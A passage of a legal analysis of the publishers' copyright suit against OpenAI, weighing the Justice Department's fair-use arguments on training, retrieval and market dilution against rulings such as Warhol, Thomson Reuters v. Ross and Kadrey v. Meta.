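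The US Department of Justice does not consistently separate the stages either. It argues that training is transformative partly because the resulting models can edit emails and translate text, but edited emails and translations are outputs. In one footnote it relies on OpenAI's statement that the company has taken steps to prevent substantial copying. In another it quotes the Second Circuit's test for the third fair use factor, which depends on how much of a work the copying makes "accessible to a public", and adds that very few outputs would reveal protected text. By that reasoning, a high rate of such outputs should be able to count against training.

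Accepting Sag's objection would do OpenAI little harm on the present evidence. He would deny fair use for training if a model, in ordinary operation, produced infringing output in very large volumes and a large percentage of the time. He gives little weight to passages that people extract under abnormal conditions. A rate of 1.2 per million is far below his threshold.

OpenAI is also more cautious than the Department. It argues that regurgitation is too rare to matter, not that Stein should ignore outputs. OpenAI could still make this argument if Stein adopted Sag's approach, but the argument depends on the conversation logs. If Stein granted the publishers' sanctions motion in full, OpenAI could no longer make it and would need the strict separation that the Department proposes.

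The Department also makes a fallback argument that does not depend on separating training from data collection and outputs. It argues that a "tiny sliver" of infringing outputs could not justify a remedy that stopped training or threatened developers with massive liability, because courts may order only what is necessary to give the plaintiffs complete relief. This is a good argument against a broad injunction, because judges can tailor injunctions to the harm. It is weaker against statutory damages, because Congress set a minimum award for each infringed work.

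### Retrieval

Judging each use separately can also help the publishers. When ChatGPT uses retrieval to answer a question about current events, it copies a few pages because they contain the information the user wants. The Department justifies training as a way to learn general patterns from a vast body of text, and that justification does not cover fetching today's article about a hurricane. The Department does not defend retrieval in the filing, but it points out that publishers can sell developers access to real-time and paywalled content even if training is fair use.

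The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, similarly distinguishes between the two uses. On 29 October 2026 it asked Stein for permission to file an amicus brief supporting neither side. Rijo reports that the foundation thinks training ChatGPT's models is probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers probably is not.

OpenAI disputes that description of what ChatGPT does. It says that Browse passes excerpts to the model without displaying them to the user, that the model combines facts from several pages, and that it limits how many words from any one source can appear in an answer. Its motion includes a real exchange from September 2024 in which a user asked when Hurricane Helene would make landfall, a fact that no newspaper owns. The Second Circuit held in *Authors Guild v. Google* that an author generally loses nothing that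 copyright protects when a reader finds a historical fact in a snippet and so does not buy the book.

OpenAI's defence is weaker when a user wants the article itself. The publishers' motion lists tools that outsiders have built on OpenAI's platform, such as "Bypass Paywall" and "Article Reader", according to PPC Land. Going by its description, Article Reader summarises paywalled items and extracts their key points. A summary that contains only facts would probably be lawful, but one that follows the article's wording closely might not be. Stein would need evidence of what these tools produce, because their names and descriptions aren't enough to show it.

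The binding decision in *Fox News v. TVEyes* (2018) shows that a company with a lawful search tool can still lose. TVEyes recorded television broadcasts and let clients search them by keyword and watch clips of up to ten minutes. Fox did not challenge the search function, but the Second Circuit held that providing the clips was not fair use because clients could watch nearly all the Fox material they wanted without Fox's permission. OpenAI can distinguish that case if ChatGPT's answers give users only facts from the pages it retrieves. If the answers often reproduce the articles' expression, as Wikimedia contends, OpenAI could win on training but lose on retrieval.

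## Whether training is a transformative use

The US Department of Justice calls training "exceedingly transformative", and much of its argument depends on that description. If Judge Stein accepts it, OpenAI's commercial motive will matter little, and the publishers will need strong evidence of market harm to win. Both California judges who ruled on language models in 2025 considered training highly transformative. But the Third Circuit found almost nothing transformative in how Ross Intelligence trained its search engine.

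### What counts as transformative

The Supreme Court adopted the term "transformative" in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose*. The rap group 2 Live Crew had released a parody of Roy Orbison's song "Oh, Pretty Woman" after the song's publisher refused permission. The Court asked whether the parody merely took the place of the original or was transformative, meaning that it added "something new, with a further purpose or different character".

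The Court also considered why the group needed this particular song. A parodist has to borrow from a work to make fun of it. A satirist who uses a famous tune to mock something else has less reason to borrow, and so needs another justification. OpenAI is closer to the satirist in this respect, because it doesn't train models in order to comment on the articles it copies.

The Second Circuit accepts some justifications other than commentary. In *Authors Guild v. Google*, the court wrote that a use can be transformative if it "expands" the original's utility. Google's search tool helped people find books without commenting on any of them.

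### The Department's comparison of purposes

The Department says that a newspaper uses language to entertain or educate readers directly, while OpenAI copies the newspaper's text to build "an intelligent, interactive model". The copies help the model learn statistical patterns in "vocabulary, syntax, and knowledge". The Department concludes that the two purposes differ in kind. It lists editing an email, translating a passage and writing a skit as things a model can do, examples it takes from *Kadrey v. Meta*.

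This fairly describes what happens to most articles. A 1994 Times report on a zoning dispute, for example, would be one of billions of texts used in training and would add very little to the model's command of English. Someone who asked ChatGPT for help with a job application would find nothing recognisable from the report in the answer.

But the Department compares the purpose of an intermediate step in OpenAI's business with the purpose of the newspaper's final product. OpenAI collects statistical patterns to build a product that writes text and answers questions, including questions about the news. The purposes of the two final products still differ a great deal, but they overlap.

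The patterns also include more than grammar. Training scores the model's guesses against the words the author chose, so the model learns from the author's choices. Some of what it learns, such as spelling and facts, is free for anyone to use. It may also learn how feature writers open a story and keep it moving. The Copyright Office argued in its 2025 report that models absorb how authors select and arrange words across whole documents, which it considered the essence of expression. The Department is right that OpenAI's goal is not to duplicate the articles, but OpenAI may still have a use for their expression.

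The Department says that OpenAI's commercial motive "does not move the needle". It relies on *Campbell*, where the Court noted that most of the uses Congress listed as examples of fair use, such as news reporting and criticism, are usually done for profit. It also quotes the rule that commercial purpose matters less as a use becomes more transformative. Both points are correct, but the second helps OpenAI only if the Department has already shown that training is highly transformative.

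### The comparison with *Google v. Oracle*

The Department's main Supreme Court precedent on this point concerns software. When Google was building Android, its operating system for phones, many programmers already knew Java, a programming language with a large set of ready-made commands. Each command had two parts. The declaring code gave it a name and a place in the overall scheme, and the implementing code made it work. For example, a programmer could type a short instruction containing "max", and the implementing code would find the larger of two numbers. Google wrote its own implementing code but copied about 11,500 lines of declaring code exactly, so that programmers could keep using the commands they knew.

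The Court held that Google's copying was fair use. In the Department's reading, the Court ruled this way because the copying helped programmers create new things and because a ban would have kept Google from using the code it had written itself. The Department argues that if Google's copying was transformative, copying text to train a model must be too.

The comparison with Google v. Oracle favours OpenAI in one respect. The Court found Google's use transformative even though the declaring code served the same function in Android as in Java, whereas articles in a training set serve a different function from the one they serve for readers.

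OpenAI's position is weaker than Google's in other respects. The Court stressed that declaring code is functional and further from the core of copyright than most computer programs, whereas a newspaper article is much closer to it. Google also took only 0.4% of the Java program's 2.86 million lines, and it took them because programmers had already learned those commands. OpenAI copied whole articles, and nobody had learned skills that depended on those articles.

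The Copyright Alliance, in an amicus brief supporting the publishers, argues that *Google v. Oracle* is distinguishable. The Second Circuit took a similar view in 2021, when the Warhol Foundation relied on the decision to defend its portrait. The court held that a ruling about functional code did not change the result for a photograph. The Department's "if that, then this" argument is therefore hasty, although *Google* supports the idea that exact copying can serve a new purpose.

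### Copying that no reader sees

The Department also says that training "does not reveal anything to the public at all". This resembles the theory of non-expressive use, which Sag helped develop long before ChatGPT. Under that theory, copyright protects an author's interest in communicating expression to the public, and copying a work by machine to extract information does not affect that interest if the work's expression is not shown to anyone.

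Courts had excused several kinds of machine copying before language models arrived.

| Decision | What the defendant copied | What its users received |
|---|---|---|
| *Sega v. Accolade* (Ninth Circuit, 1992) | Game code, to learn how to make games that ran on Sega's console | Accolade's own games |
| *Kelly v. Arriba Soft* (Ninth Circuit, 2003) | Photographs, for an image search engine | Small, low-resolution copies |
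| *A.V. v. iParadigms* (Fourth Circuit, 2009) | Students' essays, to detect plagiarism | Reports on matches with other essays |
| *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (Second Circuit, 2014) | Library books, for text search | Page numbers on which a term appeared |

Only *HathiTrust* binds Stein, and it is also the clearest example of the theory, because searchers saw none of the books' text. *Kelly* fits less well, since users saw the photographs. The court allowed the thumbnails because they helped people find images and were too small to enjoy as art.

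The plagiarism detector and the book search tool gave people information about existing works, but a language model writes new prose, which can serve some of the same purposes as the prose it was trained on. The publishers can therefore accept all of these decisions and still argue that training is different.

*Sega* is the best answer to them. Accolade copied Sega's code to make games that competed with Sega's, and the Ninth Circuit held that the copying was fair because Accolade's games contained none of Sega's protected expression. But the court also found that Accolade had no other way to get at the functional parts of the code, which copyright does not protect. OpenAI would have to show a similar need. The Department doesn't help OpenAI show this, since it "takes no position" on whether developers could afford or organise licences for the text they use.

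### The objection from *Warhol*

The Supreme Court's latest fair use decision, *Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*, makes the overlap between the two final products more important. Lynn Goldsmith photographed the musician Prince in 1981. Three years later, Vanity Fair paid her $400 to let an artist use the photograph as a reference for one illustration. The artist, Andy Warhol, made a series of portraits from it. When Prince died in 2016, the magazine's parent company paid the Warhol Foundation $10,000 to put another portrait from the series on a commemorative cover, but Goldsmith received nothing.

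The foundation argued that Warhol had given the photograph a new meaning by turning a vulnerable young man into an icon. The Court said a new meaning was not enough by itself. Both pictures were portraits of Prince that magazines could use to illustrate stories about him. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the first factor will often weigh against a commercial use whose purpose is the same as the original's or very similar, unless the user has some other justification for the copying.

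IAPP's *Generative AI and intellectual property* adds that *Warhol* made transformative use a matter of degree, and that it does not settle the other three fair use factors. A judge now has to weigh how different the new purpose is against the commercial character of the use.

This helps the publishers' argument that ChatGPT and their articles serve the same purpose. They say OpenAI copies expression so that a machine can produce more expression for the same audience. The Copyright Alliance argues that AI training has no transformative purpose, and that *Warhol* has "significantly undermined" the earlier decisions OpenAI and Microsoft rely on. It also argues that even if the defendants had a transformative purpose, that would not decide the outcome.

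The Department cites *Warhol* for the principle that courts judge each use separately, but it never applies the decision's test of shared purpose, even in its discussion of transformative use. This is a serious gap because the Second Circuit has already applied that stricter test in *Hachette v. Internet Archive* (2024), where a nonprofit scanned printed books and lent out the digital copies. The court held that the scans were not transformative because people used them to read the books.

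### The reply to the objection

OpenAI and Microsoft argue that fair use applies to training "for all the same reasons" as in earlier cases, a statement the Copyright Alliance quotes and disputes. OpenAI adds that users get the news through Browse, not through training.

*Warhol* partly supports the defendants. The Court judged a single licence, under which Warhol's portrait appeared on a magazine cover where Goldsmith's photograph could have appeared instead. An article in a training set isn't shown to readers. The Court also distinguished Warhol's soup can paintings, which reproduce Campbell's advertising logo to comment on consumerism, from a use of the logo to sell soup, so whether copying a picture is fair can depend on how the copy is used.

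*Hachette* doesn't settle the matter for the publishers either, because the Internet Archive's borrowers read the scanned books in full, while ChatGPT's users rarely see the articles in its training data.

OpenAI faces a difficulty because a court can look beyond the act of copying when it describes the purpose of a use. The Second Circuit judged Google's book scans by the product they made possible. If Judge Stein judges training copies the same way, he will have to decide what ChatGPT is for. The defendants' best answer is that it has many uses, most of them unrelated to journalism.

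### *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*

The Third Circuit had to decide a case in which the product had only one purpose. Ross began with three computer science students at the University of Toronto who entered a competition to build something with Watson, IBM's question-answering computer. They wanted to build a search engine that would let lawyers ask legal questions in ordinary English and answer with passages from a collection of about ten million judicial opinions.

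As Montgomery-Reeves explains in her opinion, Ross hired LegalEase Solutions to help teach the system which passages answered which questions. LegalEase and a subcontractor wrote about 25,000 training memos. Each contained a legal question and four to six passages from judicial opinions, which the writers labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant.

The writers took thousands of their questions from Westlaw's headnotes. For example, a headnote stating that a landlord must return a deposit within thirty days could become a question about when a landlord must return a deposit. The "great" answer was most often the passage that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. The writers therefore used both Westlaw's wording and its editorial judgement about which passages mattered.

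Ross's own expert identified 2,830 headnotes that closely resembled the memo questions but differed significantly from the judges' words. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, reviewed them and found that no reasonable juror could doubt that 2,243 were copied. The appeal concerned those 2,243.

In 2023, Bibas left fair use for a jury to decide, partly because the parties disputed whether the training was transformative. In *Memorandum Opinion*, Bibas (2025) revised that decision and ruled for Thomson Reuters, writing that "a wise man knows when he is wrong". In *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, Sag (2025) thought that Bibas had confused the first factor with the fourth by treating Ross's plan to compete as evidence about its purpose. Critics quoted by Project DisCo, a technology policy blog, complained that Bibas had not addressed the decisions on plagiarism detection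 and book search.

On appeal, Ross called its use "spectacularly transformative", much like the phrase from *Bartz* that the Department later quoted, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ross Urges 3rd Cir. to Reverse First AI Training Fair Use Ruling* (2025). Tushnet, Sag, Edward Lee and two other law professors filed an amicus brief arguing that training is fair use, as Tushnet explains in *A couple of Third Circuit amicus briefs* (2025). At oral argument, Ross's lawyer told the judges that the case brought into question "the core technology of the AI revolution", according to the Third Circuit transcript (2026). Judge Restrepo soon asked him to talk about market harm instead.

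The appeals court ruled for Thomson Reuters. Montgomery-Reeves wrote that Ross "aspired to be a direct competitor" by using the headnotes "for a highly similar purpose". *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) describes her reasoning in detail. She accepted that training was arguably a slightly different use from showing headnotes to lawyers. But Westlaw and Ross both used the headnotes to help researchers find relevant law, so she called Ross's use "minimally transformative, at best".

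By Brinsa's account, the court distinguished Google Books because the search tool had a different purpose from reading and could lead people to buy the books, while Ross wanted to replace Westlaw. It distinguished *Sega* and *Google v. Oracle* because the copying in those cases was necessary. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," the court wrote. Ross could have based its questions on the ten million opinions it already had, but it used the headnotes because they were quicker.

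The court found that the fourth factor favored Thomson Reuters because Ross was building a substitute for Westlaw in the same market. Ross had priced its service in line with Westlaw's and advertised against it, and some law firms had switched. The two courts agreed on every factor except the third. Jenner & Block's *Court Decides That Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use* reports which factors Bibas had decided for each side.

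| Factor | Bibas, 2025 | Third Circuit, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character | Thomson Reuters | Thomson Reuters |
| Nature of the work | Ross | Ross, slightly |
| Amount used | Ross | Thomson Reuters |
| Market effect | Thomson Reuters | Thomson Reuters |

### How far the ruling reaches ChatGPT

Copyright groups disagreed about the decision within days. The title of Madigan (2026), *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, states the Copyright Alliance's view. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) described the ruling as a disservice to fair use and said the court had misapplied merger, the doctrine that denies protection to expression when an idea can be put in only a few ways. Merger may well apply to a sentence summarising a rule of law but usually doesn't apply to a newspaper article, so that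 part of the dispute matters little to OpenAI.

OpenAI can distinguish the ruling on its facts. The law firm Patterson Belknap predicted after the 2025 decision that developers of generative AI would stress that Ross's model competed directly with Westlaw and that they trained theirs for a different purpose. This is a good argument, because Ross copied one company's material to build a product for that company's customers, while OpenAI copied text of almost every kind to build a product that people use for programming, translation, homework and much else.

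The Third Circuit's reasoning about purpose is harder to dismiss. Ross asked the judges to look at the training step, in which no customer saw a headnote, but they looked at the finished service. The Department asks Stein to consider only the training step. If he follows the Third Circuit, he will reject that part of the Department's method, though he could still find that ChatGPT's purpose differs from a newspaper's.

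Ross lost even though it had a stronger claim to non-expressive use than OpenAI, whose models produce expression. OpenAI is therefore unlikely to persuade a court that follows *Ross* merely by arguing that the public never sees the training copies.

The passage about ease and necessity raises the factual question of whether OpenAI needed to copy the publishers' articles, which the ruling doesn't settle. Google had to scan a book to tell people what was in it. A language model needs an enormous and varied body of text, but no single article is necessary. The publishers can point to text that is out of copyright or available under licence, and OpenAI can answer that there isn't enough of it, or that it is too old or too narrow. The evidence on that point matters more than any comparison with headnotes.

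### Three uses of a model

The competing approaches give different answers depending on what a model does.

Suppose first that a tenant asks ChatGPT to draft an email to a landlord about a broken boiler. The model may have learned some of its fluency from newspapers, but people don't use newspapers to draft emails. Training for this purpose is transformative whether a court looks at the training step or the finished product.

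Suppose someone asks ChatGPT to explain what the city council decided yesterday. The model cannot have learned this in training, so ChatGPT has to retrieve a page that reports it. Using that page to tell someone the news is close to the newspaper's own purpose, and *Warhol* makes such a use hard to defend as transformative, though OpenAI can still argue that it takes only facts. Training supplied the more general ability to read a page and explain it. The purpose of training overlaps more with the newspaper's if the question is about a scandal from 2019, because the model may then answer from what it learned from old articles.

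Suppose a company fine-tunes an existing model on a million Times articles and sells subscribers a daily news report written by the model. The report contains new facts and copies none of the Times's sentences. On the Department's account, the training is still highly transformative because the model learned statistical patterns from the articles, but under the Third Circuit's reasoning the company looks very much like Ross. The Copyright Office would also be sceptical, because it wrote in its report that training a model on one type of work to produce material for the same audience is modestly transformative at best.

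The Third Circuit's approach gives the more sensible result in the last case, where the company chose the Times because of how its journalists write. The company's defenders could say that anyone may write news in that style and that Accolade was allowed to make rival games, but Accolade copied code to find out how a console worked. The Department's description fits both this company and the developer of a general assistant, since every language model learns statistical patterns. If that were enough, every developer would win on the first factor.

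OpenAI's models can do all of these tasks, and OpenAI doesn't copy each article separately for each task, so Stein can't call the same copy transformative for emails but not for news. He would have to decide how much of the model's overall purpose overlaps with the newspapers'. The sample of 20 million conversations could show what share of ChatGPT conversations are about the news. Unless that share is large, OpenAI should win the first factor on general training, though by less than "spectacularly" implies.

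A court might reach a different conclusion about fine-tuning. The Department insists that courts examine each specific use, and further training on selected news articles is arguably a separate use with a narrower purpose. The publishers could use the Department's principle against OpenAI if they can show that the company fine-tuned a model on their articles to improve its handling of news.

### The second and third factors

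The Department covers the two remaining factors in one footnote. It says the second, the nature of the work, probably favours OpenAI because training's transformative purpose is relevant to this factor too. That adds nothing to the argument about the first factor. The more common argument is that news reports are largely factual and so get less protection than fiction. The Third Circuit gave Ross a slight advantage for a similar reason.

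Even this argument has limits in Stein's court, because the Second Circuit wrote in the Google Books case that nobody could seriously claim a right to copy and redistribute news reports merely because they are factual. The argument also doesn't help OpenAI against the novelists.

The third fair use factor, the amount of the work used, seems to favour the plaintiffs because OpenAI copied entire works. The Department responds that the Second Circuit's test is how much of a work the public can see, and that training alone makes nothing accessible to the public.

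The two courts in *Ross* disagreed about this factor. Bibas found that it favored Ross because the search engine's users never saw a headnote. By Brinsa's account, the Third Circuit asked instead whether Ross had taken more than it needed. Ross said it had used only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, or about 22,400. (The 2,243 in the appeal are 0.008%, so Ross was presumably counting all the headnotes its contractors had used.) The court answered that each headnote was a complete work and that Ross had needed none of them.

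The Department has the stronger argument on this point in New York, where Stein must follow the Google Books decision. The Second Circuit also considered whether the copying was necessary, but it found that Google had to copy whole books to make them searchable. OpenAI can argue that a model needs the whole of a long article to learn how it fits together. OpenAI must still show that what ChatGPT gives the public doesn't serve as a competing substitute for the articles, so the third factor depends largely on the fourth.

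## Market harm: substitutes for an article versus general competition

The Justice Department acknowledges that ChatGPT may compete with newspapers, but argues that this competition counts under the fourth fair use factor, market harm, only if ChatGPT gives readers the newspapers' own expression. If Judge Stein agrees, the publishers could prove that ChatGPT draws readers away from them and still lose on this factor.

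### Three ways to lose a reader

Suppose the Times publishes an investigation into lead in a city's water. ChatGPT could reproduce several paragraphs of it or paraphrase its findings. People could also use ChatGPT to write thousands of other articles about water and city politics, which would compete for the same readers without copying anything. Market dilution is the theory that competition from a large volume of such articles counts as harm under the fourth fair use factor.

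| What ChatGPT produces | Harm, on the Department's view? | Harm, on the dilution theory? |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs of the investigation | Yes, if they are a significant substitute, but the harm counts against the output and not the training | Yes |
| The findings in new words | No | Arguably, if enough readers switch |
| Thousands of new articles on similar subjects | No | Yes |

Experts quoted in Law360's *News Orgs Need To Show AI Uses More Than Just Facts* think news organisations must show either that chatbots use their prose or that AI is diluting the market for human journalism. Copied prose is a weak basis for the publishers' case, since OpenAI's expert found only about one verbatim reproduction per million conversations. The publishers therefore need Judge Stein to count as market harm at least some of the readers they lose to restated facts or new AI writing.

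### Why the Department requires similarity

The US Department of Justice builds its rule mostly from *Authors Guild v. Google*, in four steps:

1. A use harms the market for a work only if it acts as a substitute for the work.
2. Some lost sales are not enough. The substitute has to compete significantly.
3. Copyright protects only the author's manner of expression, so the substitute must give the public a significant amount of that expression.
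4. An output that is not substantially similar to an article does not take its expression, and so "cannot cause" the kind of market harm that counts.

The decisions that bind Stein strongly support the first three steps. In the Google Books case, the Second Circuit imagined a student who needs to know when Franklin Roosevelt contracted polio, finds the year in a snippet from a biography, and no longer needs the book. The author has lost a sale, but only because the snippet supplied a fact, and copyright does not protect facts. In *Campbell*, the Supreme Court went further and said that a parody may destroy demand for the original, as a savage theatre review can, without causing any harm that copyright recognises.

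The last step goes beyond its source. The Second Circuit allowed for exceptions when it wrote that losses like the biographer's will "generally" involve interests that copyright does not protect, but the Department's "cannot" allows none. Substantial similarity is also a test for whether a second work infringes, and it isn't needed to establish that OpenAI copied, because OpenAI copied whole articles in training. The court still has to decide whether the law should excuse that copying. For that decision, the statute requires judges to consider the copying's effect on the market and does not mention similarity.

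The Third Circuit found market harm in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* without requiring similar outputs. The case involved one company trying to replace one product, which is much narrower than competition from a large volume of writing by millions of people, but it shows that an appeals court can find harm even when the competing product reveals none of the copied text.

### *Kadrey v. Meta*

The dilution theory gained most of its influence from a case that the copyright owners lost. Thirteen authors, including Sarah Silverman and Ta-Nehisi Coates, sued Meta for training its Llama models on pirated copies of their books. On 25 June 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria of the federal district court in San Francisco ruled that the training was fair use on the evidence before him.

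The authors argued that Llama could reproduce parts of their books and that Meta's copying had deprived them of licence fees. Chhabria rejected both arguments. Even with prompts designed to extract text, nobody had obtained more than about 50 words from any book, and he did not think the authors were entitled to a market for training licences.

He then explained how he thought they could have won. A person with a language model can produce books in a tiny fraction of the time human authors need, and those books may compete with the ones the model learned from. Chhabria gave the example of a model trained on biographies. It might not hurt sales of Robert Caro's volumes on Lyndon Johnson, but it could take readers from less famous books about Johnson, and fewer people would then write them. He called this indirect substitution.

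Chhabria expected dilution to defeat fair use in many cases, and wrote that developers "will generally need to pay copyright holders" for training material. But the authors suing Meta had barely mentioned the theory and offered no meaningful evidence for it, while Meta's expert had found no effect on sales of their books, so Chhabria ruled for Meta. He stressed that the authors had made the wrong arguments and that his decision affected only those thirteen plaintiffs.

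He also thought the danger would vary with the kind of work. The news publishers quote his suggestion that news articles may be especially vulnerable to indirect competition, PPC Land reports. According to Axios, the Times says that *Kadrey* and *Bartz* don't help OpenAI because the authors in those cases failed to show that AI outputs competed with their books.

### The Copyright Office's version

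The Copyright Office had endorsed a similar theory about six weeks earlier. In its May 2025 report, the Office acknowledged that it was entering "uncharted territory" but saw no reason to read the fourth factor narrowly, because the statute refers to the "effect" on the market without limiting the kind of effect.

The Office's main example was romance fiction. If thousands of AI-generated romance novels go on sale, people will probably buy fewer of the human-written ones that the model trained on, and readers will have more trouble finding them. The Office also mentioned royalty pools, where a service divides a fixed sum among everyone whose work its customers use. More works in the pool can mean less money for each, even if total demand holds steady. The Office thought outputs that imitate an author's style could also do harm, although copyright doesn't protect style.

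The Office treated dilution as one harm to weigh alongside lost sales and lost licensing opportunities. Chhabria went further and expected dilution to decide many cases. Both based the theory mainly on how quickly and cheaply a model can produce competing works.

### The Department's objections

The Department's first objection is that Chhabria's remarks were dicta, made "without the benefit of briefing" on the theory. This is accurate, since Meta won and he didn't need the theory to reach that result. But his ruling doesn't bind Stein anyway, so calling the remarks dicta makes little difference. The complaint about briefing is also outdated, because the publishers have now argued dilution in full and at least 44 of the 56 amicus briefs discuss it, according to a Chamber of Progress count cited by Kang.

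Next, the Department says that Chhabria "collapsed" training and output into one continuous use. In its view, training has no market effect because it releases nothing to the public. That position is hard to defend under the statute, which has courts consider the effect "of the use", because copying can affect a market through the product it makes possible. The Department itself credits training with the stories, songs and film scripts that people write with the finished models, and a judge who counts those benefits can hardly ignore the harm that outputs cause.

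OpenAI has a better argument for the same result in an older decision, *Sega v. Accolade*. The Ninth Circuit considered the games that Accolade made after copying Sega's code and accepted that they might affect Sega's sales, but it treated them as legitimate competition that copyright should not suppress. A judge could follow that approach and still acknowledge that training has consequences.

The strongest objection is that Chhabria compared AI-written books with human-written books of the same genre, and nobody owns a genre. The Department quotes a court's remark that no poet can claim copyright in the form of a sonnet or a limerick. It also cites Edward Lee's 2026 article *Copyright Dilution Under Constitutional Scrutiny*, which argues that works sharing only a genre with the original "copy no protected elements" and so cannot harm its market in the sense relevant to fair use.

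Supporters of dilution can answer that the theory gives nobody ownership of a genre. OpenAI would owe the Times nothing if it trained a model on licensed or out-of-copyright text, even if that model competed with every newspaper in the country. It would be liable only for copying the articles. This answer is only partly satisfactory, because if the copying becomes unlawful when the resulting product competes too well, a publisher's control over copying does give it some control over competition in facts, subjects and styles that copyright leaves free.

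### Joan Didion's typewriter

Joan Didion typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories as a teenager to learn how his sentences worked. The Department argues that under Chhabria's logic she would have owed Hemingway something "every time she published a piece", because her training and her writing would count as a single use and her work competed with other literature.

The Didion example exaggerates what Chhabria's theory implies. A court would examine her copying once, when she typed the stories, and would not impose new liability for each essay she later wrote. It would also find no measurable effect on Hemingway's sales, because one writer produces only a few books in a decade and someone who admires Hemingway may well read both authors. Chhabria had in mind a product that lets anyone generate competing books with almost no effort.

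Judge Chhabria had already rejected a similar comparison in *Kadrey*. Two days earlier, in *Bartz*, Judge Alsup had written that the plaintiffs might as well complain that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce an explosion of competing works. Chhabria replied that teaching children is nothing like building a tool that lets a single person produce countless competing works.

The Department could respond that courts assess a use as if it were widespread. Schools have taught millions of people to write by having them read and imitate published authors, and those people produce nearly all the competition that authors face. Copyright law has never treated that competition as harm. If competition from people who learned from a book doesn't count at all, a thousand times as much of it shouldn't count either.

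Whether that response succeeds depends on why the law ignores competition from human learners. If it does so because they take only ideas and technique, the same reasoning applies to a model, however much the model writes. If it does so because human writing is slow and costly enough for earlier authors to keep earning a living, the reasoning may not extend to a model. Courts have emphasised the first reason, which favours OpenAI. But they decided those cases when nobody could produce a competing book in an afternoon, so they never had to choose between the two reasons.

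### Whether scale should change the rule

The argument for counting dilution as market harm rests on the purpose of copyright, which is to give authors a financial incentive to write. If cheap machine-written articles take enough advertising and attention from human journalists, publishers will commission less reporting, and the public will lose work that it values. The publisher loses the same revenue whether or not those articles copy its sentences. The Supreme Court has also said that fair use should take account of significant changes in technology.

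Authors Alliance, a nonprofit that supports wider access to authors' work, answers that this is "ordinary competition". The group warns in its amicus brief, which Kang quotes, that a legal rule "does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it". A court that accepted dilution for language models might have to consider it when a film studio studies its rivals' scripts, or when a software firm copies code to make compatible products. The Electronic Frontier Foundation argues that Julia Quinn, who wrote *Bridgerton*, cannot use copyright to keep AI-assisted romances off the market if they copy nothing from it, even if readers choose them.

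Lee's objection also has a constitutional side. The Supreme Court has said that copyright law accommodates free speech partly by leaving facts and ideas open to everyone. Penalising new speech for competing with old speech, even when their expression doesn't overlap, is in tension with that accommodation. The Department alludes to this when it says that Congress could rewrite the principles of copyright "subject to any applicable constitutional constraints".

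The statute's wording is also less helpful to the publishers than the Copyright Office suggests. "Effect" is a broad word, but *Campbell* shows that some effects don't count. The section also refers to the market for "the copyrighted work", meaning the work the defendant copied. OpenAI says that more than 95% of the Times articles in the case appeared before it was founded in 2015. AI-written news would mainly hurt the Times's future journalism and would probably do little to the market for an article from 1962. The publishers can say that old articles keep some value in an archive, but their strongest argument about incentives concerns future articles.

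*Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (Sag, 2026) offers a possible middle position. It argues that individual copyrights are a poor fit for the "speculative collective harms" that plaintiffs call dilution, but accepts that "indirect expressive substitution" may count in appropriate circumstances. A service trained on one columnist's work and sold to that columnist's readers could plausibly qualify, because the loss would fall on identifiable works and the developer would have chosen them for their expression. General training on billions of web pages is much harder to fit into such an exception.

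### What OpenAI's own executives wrote

The New York Times' *Third Amended Complaint* (2026) accuses OpenAI and Microsoft of using its journalism to build "substitutive products". *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) describes documents unsealed on 17 September in which Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, also called OpenAI's products "largely substitutive, period" and expected them to become more so as they improved. He wrote that publishers face an "existential threat" from these products.

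Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that chatbots give people information on the AI platform itself, so people no longer need to go to the underlying source. Microsoft's own figures support his testimony. The click-through rate for Times and Daily News web addresses was 83% to 93% lower in Copilot than in Bing's ordinary search results.

This is good evidence that chatbots replace visits to news sites. It doesn't establish that they replace the newspapers' expression, because a reader may skip the article after getting the one fact she wanted. Nadella's testimony and the click rates also concern products that search the web, so they are more directly relevant to retrieval than to training. The comparison of click rates is an imperfect measure even of lost visits, since people may ask Copilot different kinds of questions than they type into Bing.

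A message from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has more to do with training. He wrote that the company's models were "particularly good at predicting text of news articles" and "excellent at news". The publishers can use this to argue that the models learned how journalists write as well as what they reported. The message makes it more believable that the models' output competes with newspapers, but it doesn't show that anyone reads that output in place of one.

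The lawyers Abu-Fadel summarises disagree about how much the documents hurt OpenAI. Alan Chapell, the privacy consultant, thinks Turley's statement "likely eviscerates the fair use defense". Another lawyer considers the documents harmful but not decisive, because courts have still found training transformative. The second view is closer to current law. Turley was writing about business, where a substitute is anything customers use instead, but under the Google Books decision Stein has to ask what customers get from the substitute.

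The messages make it awkward for OpenAI to argue that its products have no effect on publishers. If Stein adopts a broader idea of market harm, Turley's prediction that substitution will grow could be among the publishers' best evidence, because the fourth factor covers potential markets as well as existing ones.

### Traffic and revenue

OpenAI says the publishers have suffered no harm under any definition. Its expert, the economist Avi Goldfarb, used data on individual internet users to test whether people visited the publishers' websites less after they began using ChatGPT. He found no effect. He had too little data to run this test for The Intercept and the Center for Investigative Reporting, so he examined their overall traffic and again found no effect. OpenAI says the publishers' experts criticised his work but produced no analysis of their own showing that ChatGPT had reduced traffic.

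The Times has also prospered since ChatGPT's release. Its revenue has risen, and by OpenAI's account it passed its goal of 12 million subscribers in 2025 and is on course for 15 million by the end of 2027. PPC Land reports that its digital advertising revenue rose 20.7% to $114 million in the second quarter of 2026. Ziff Davis's revenue grew 3.5% in 2025, but in August 2026 the company wrote down its health media business by $54.8 million as advertising revenue there fell. The public record does not show whether AI was the cause.

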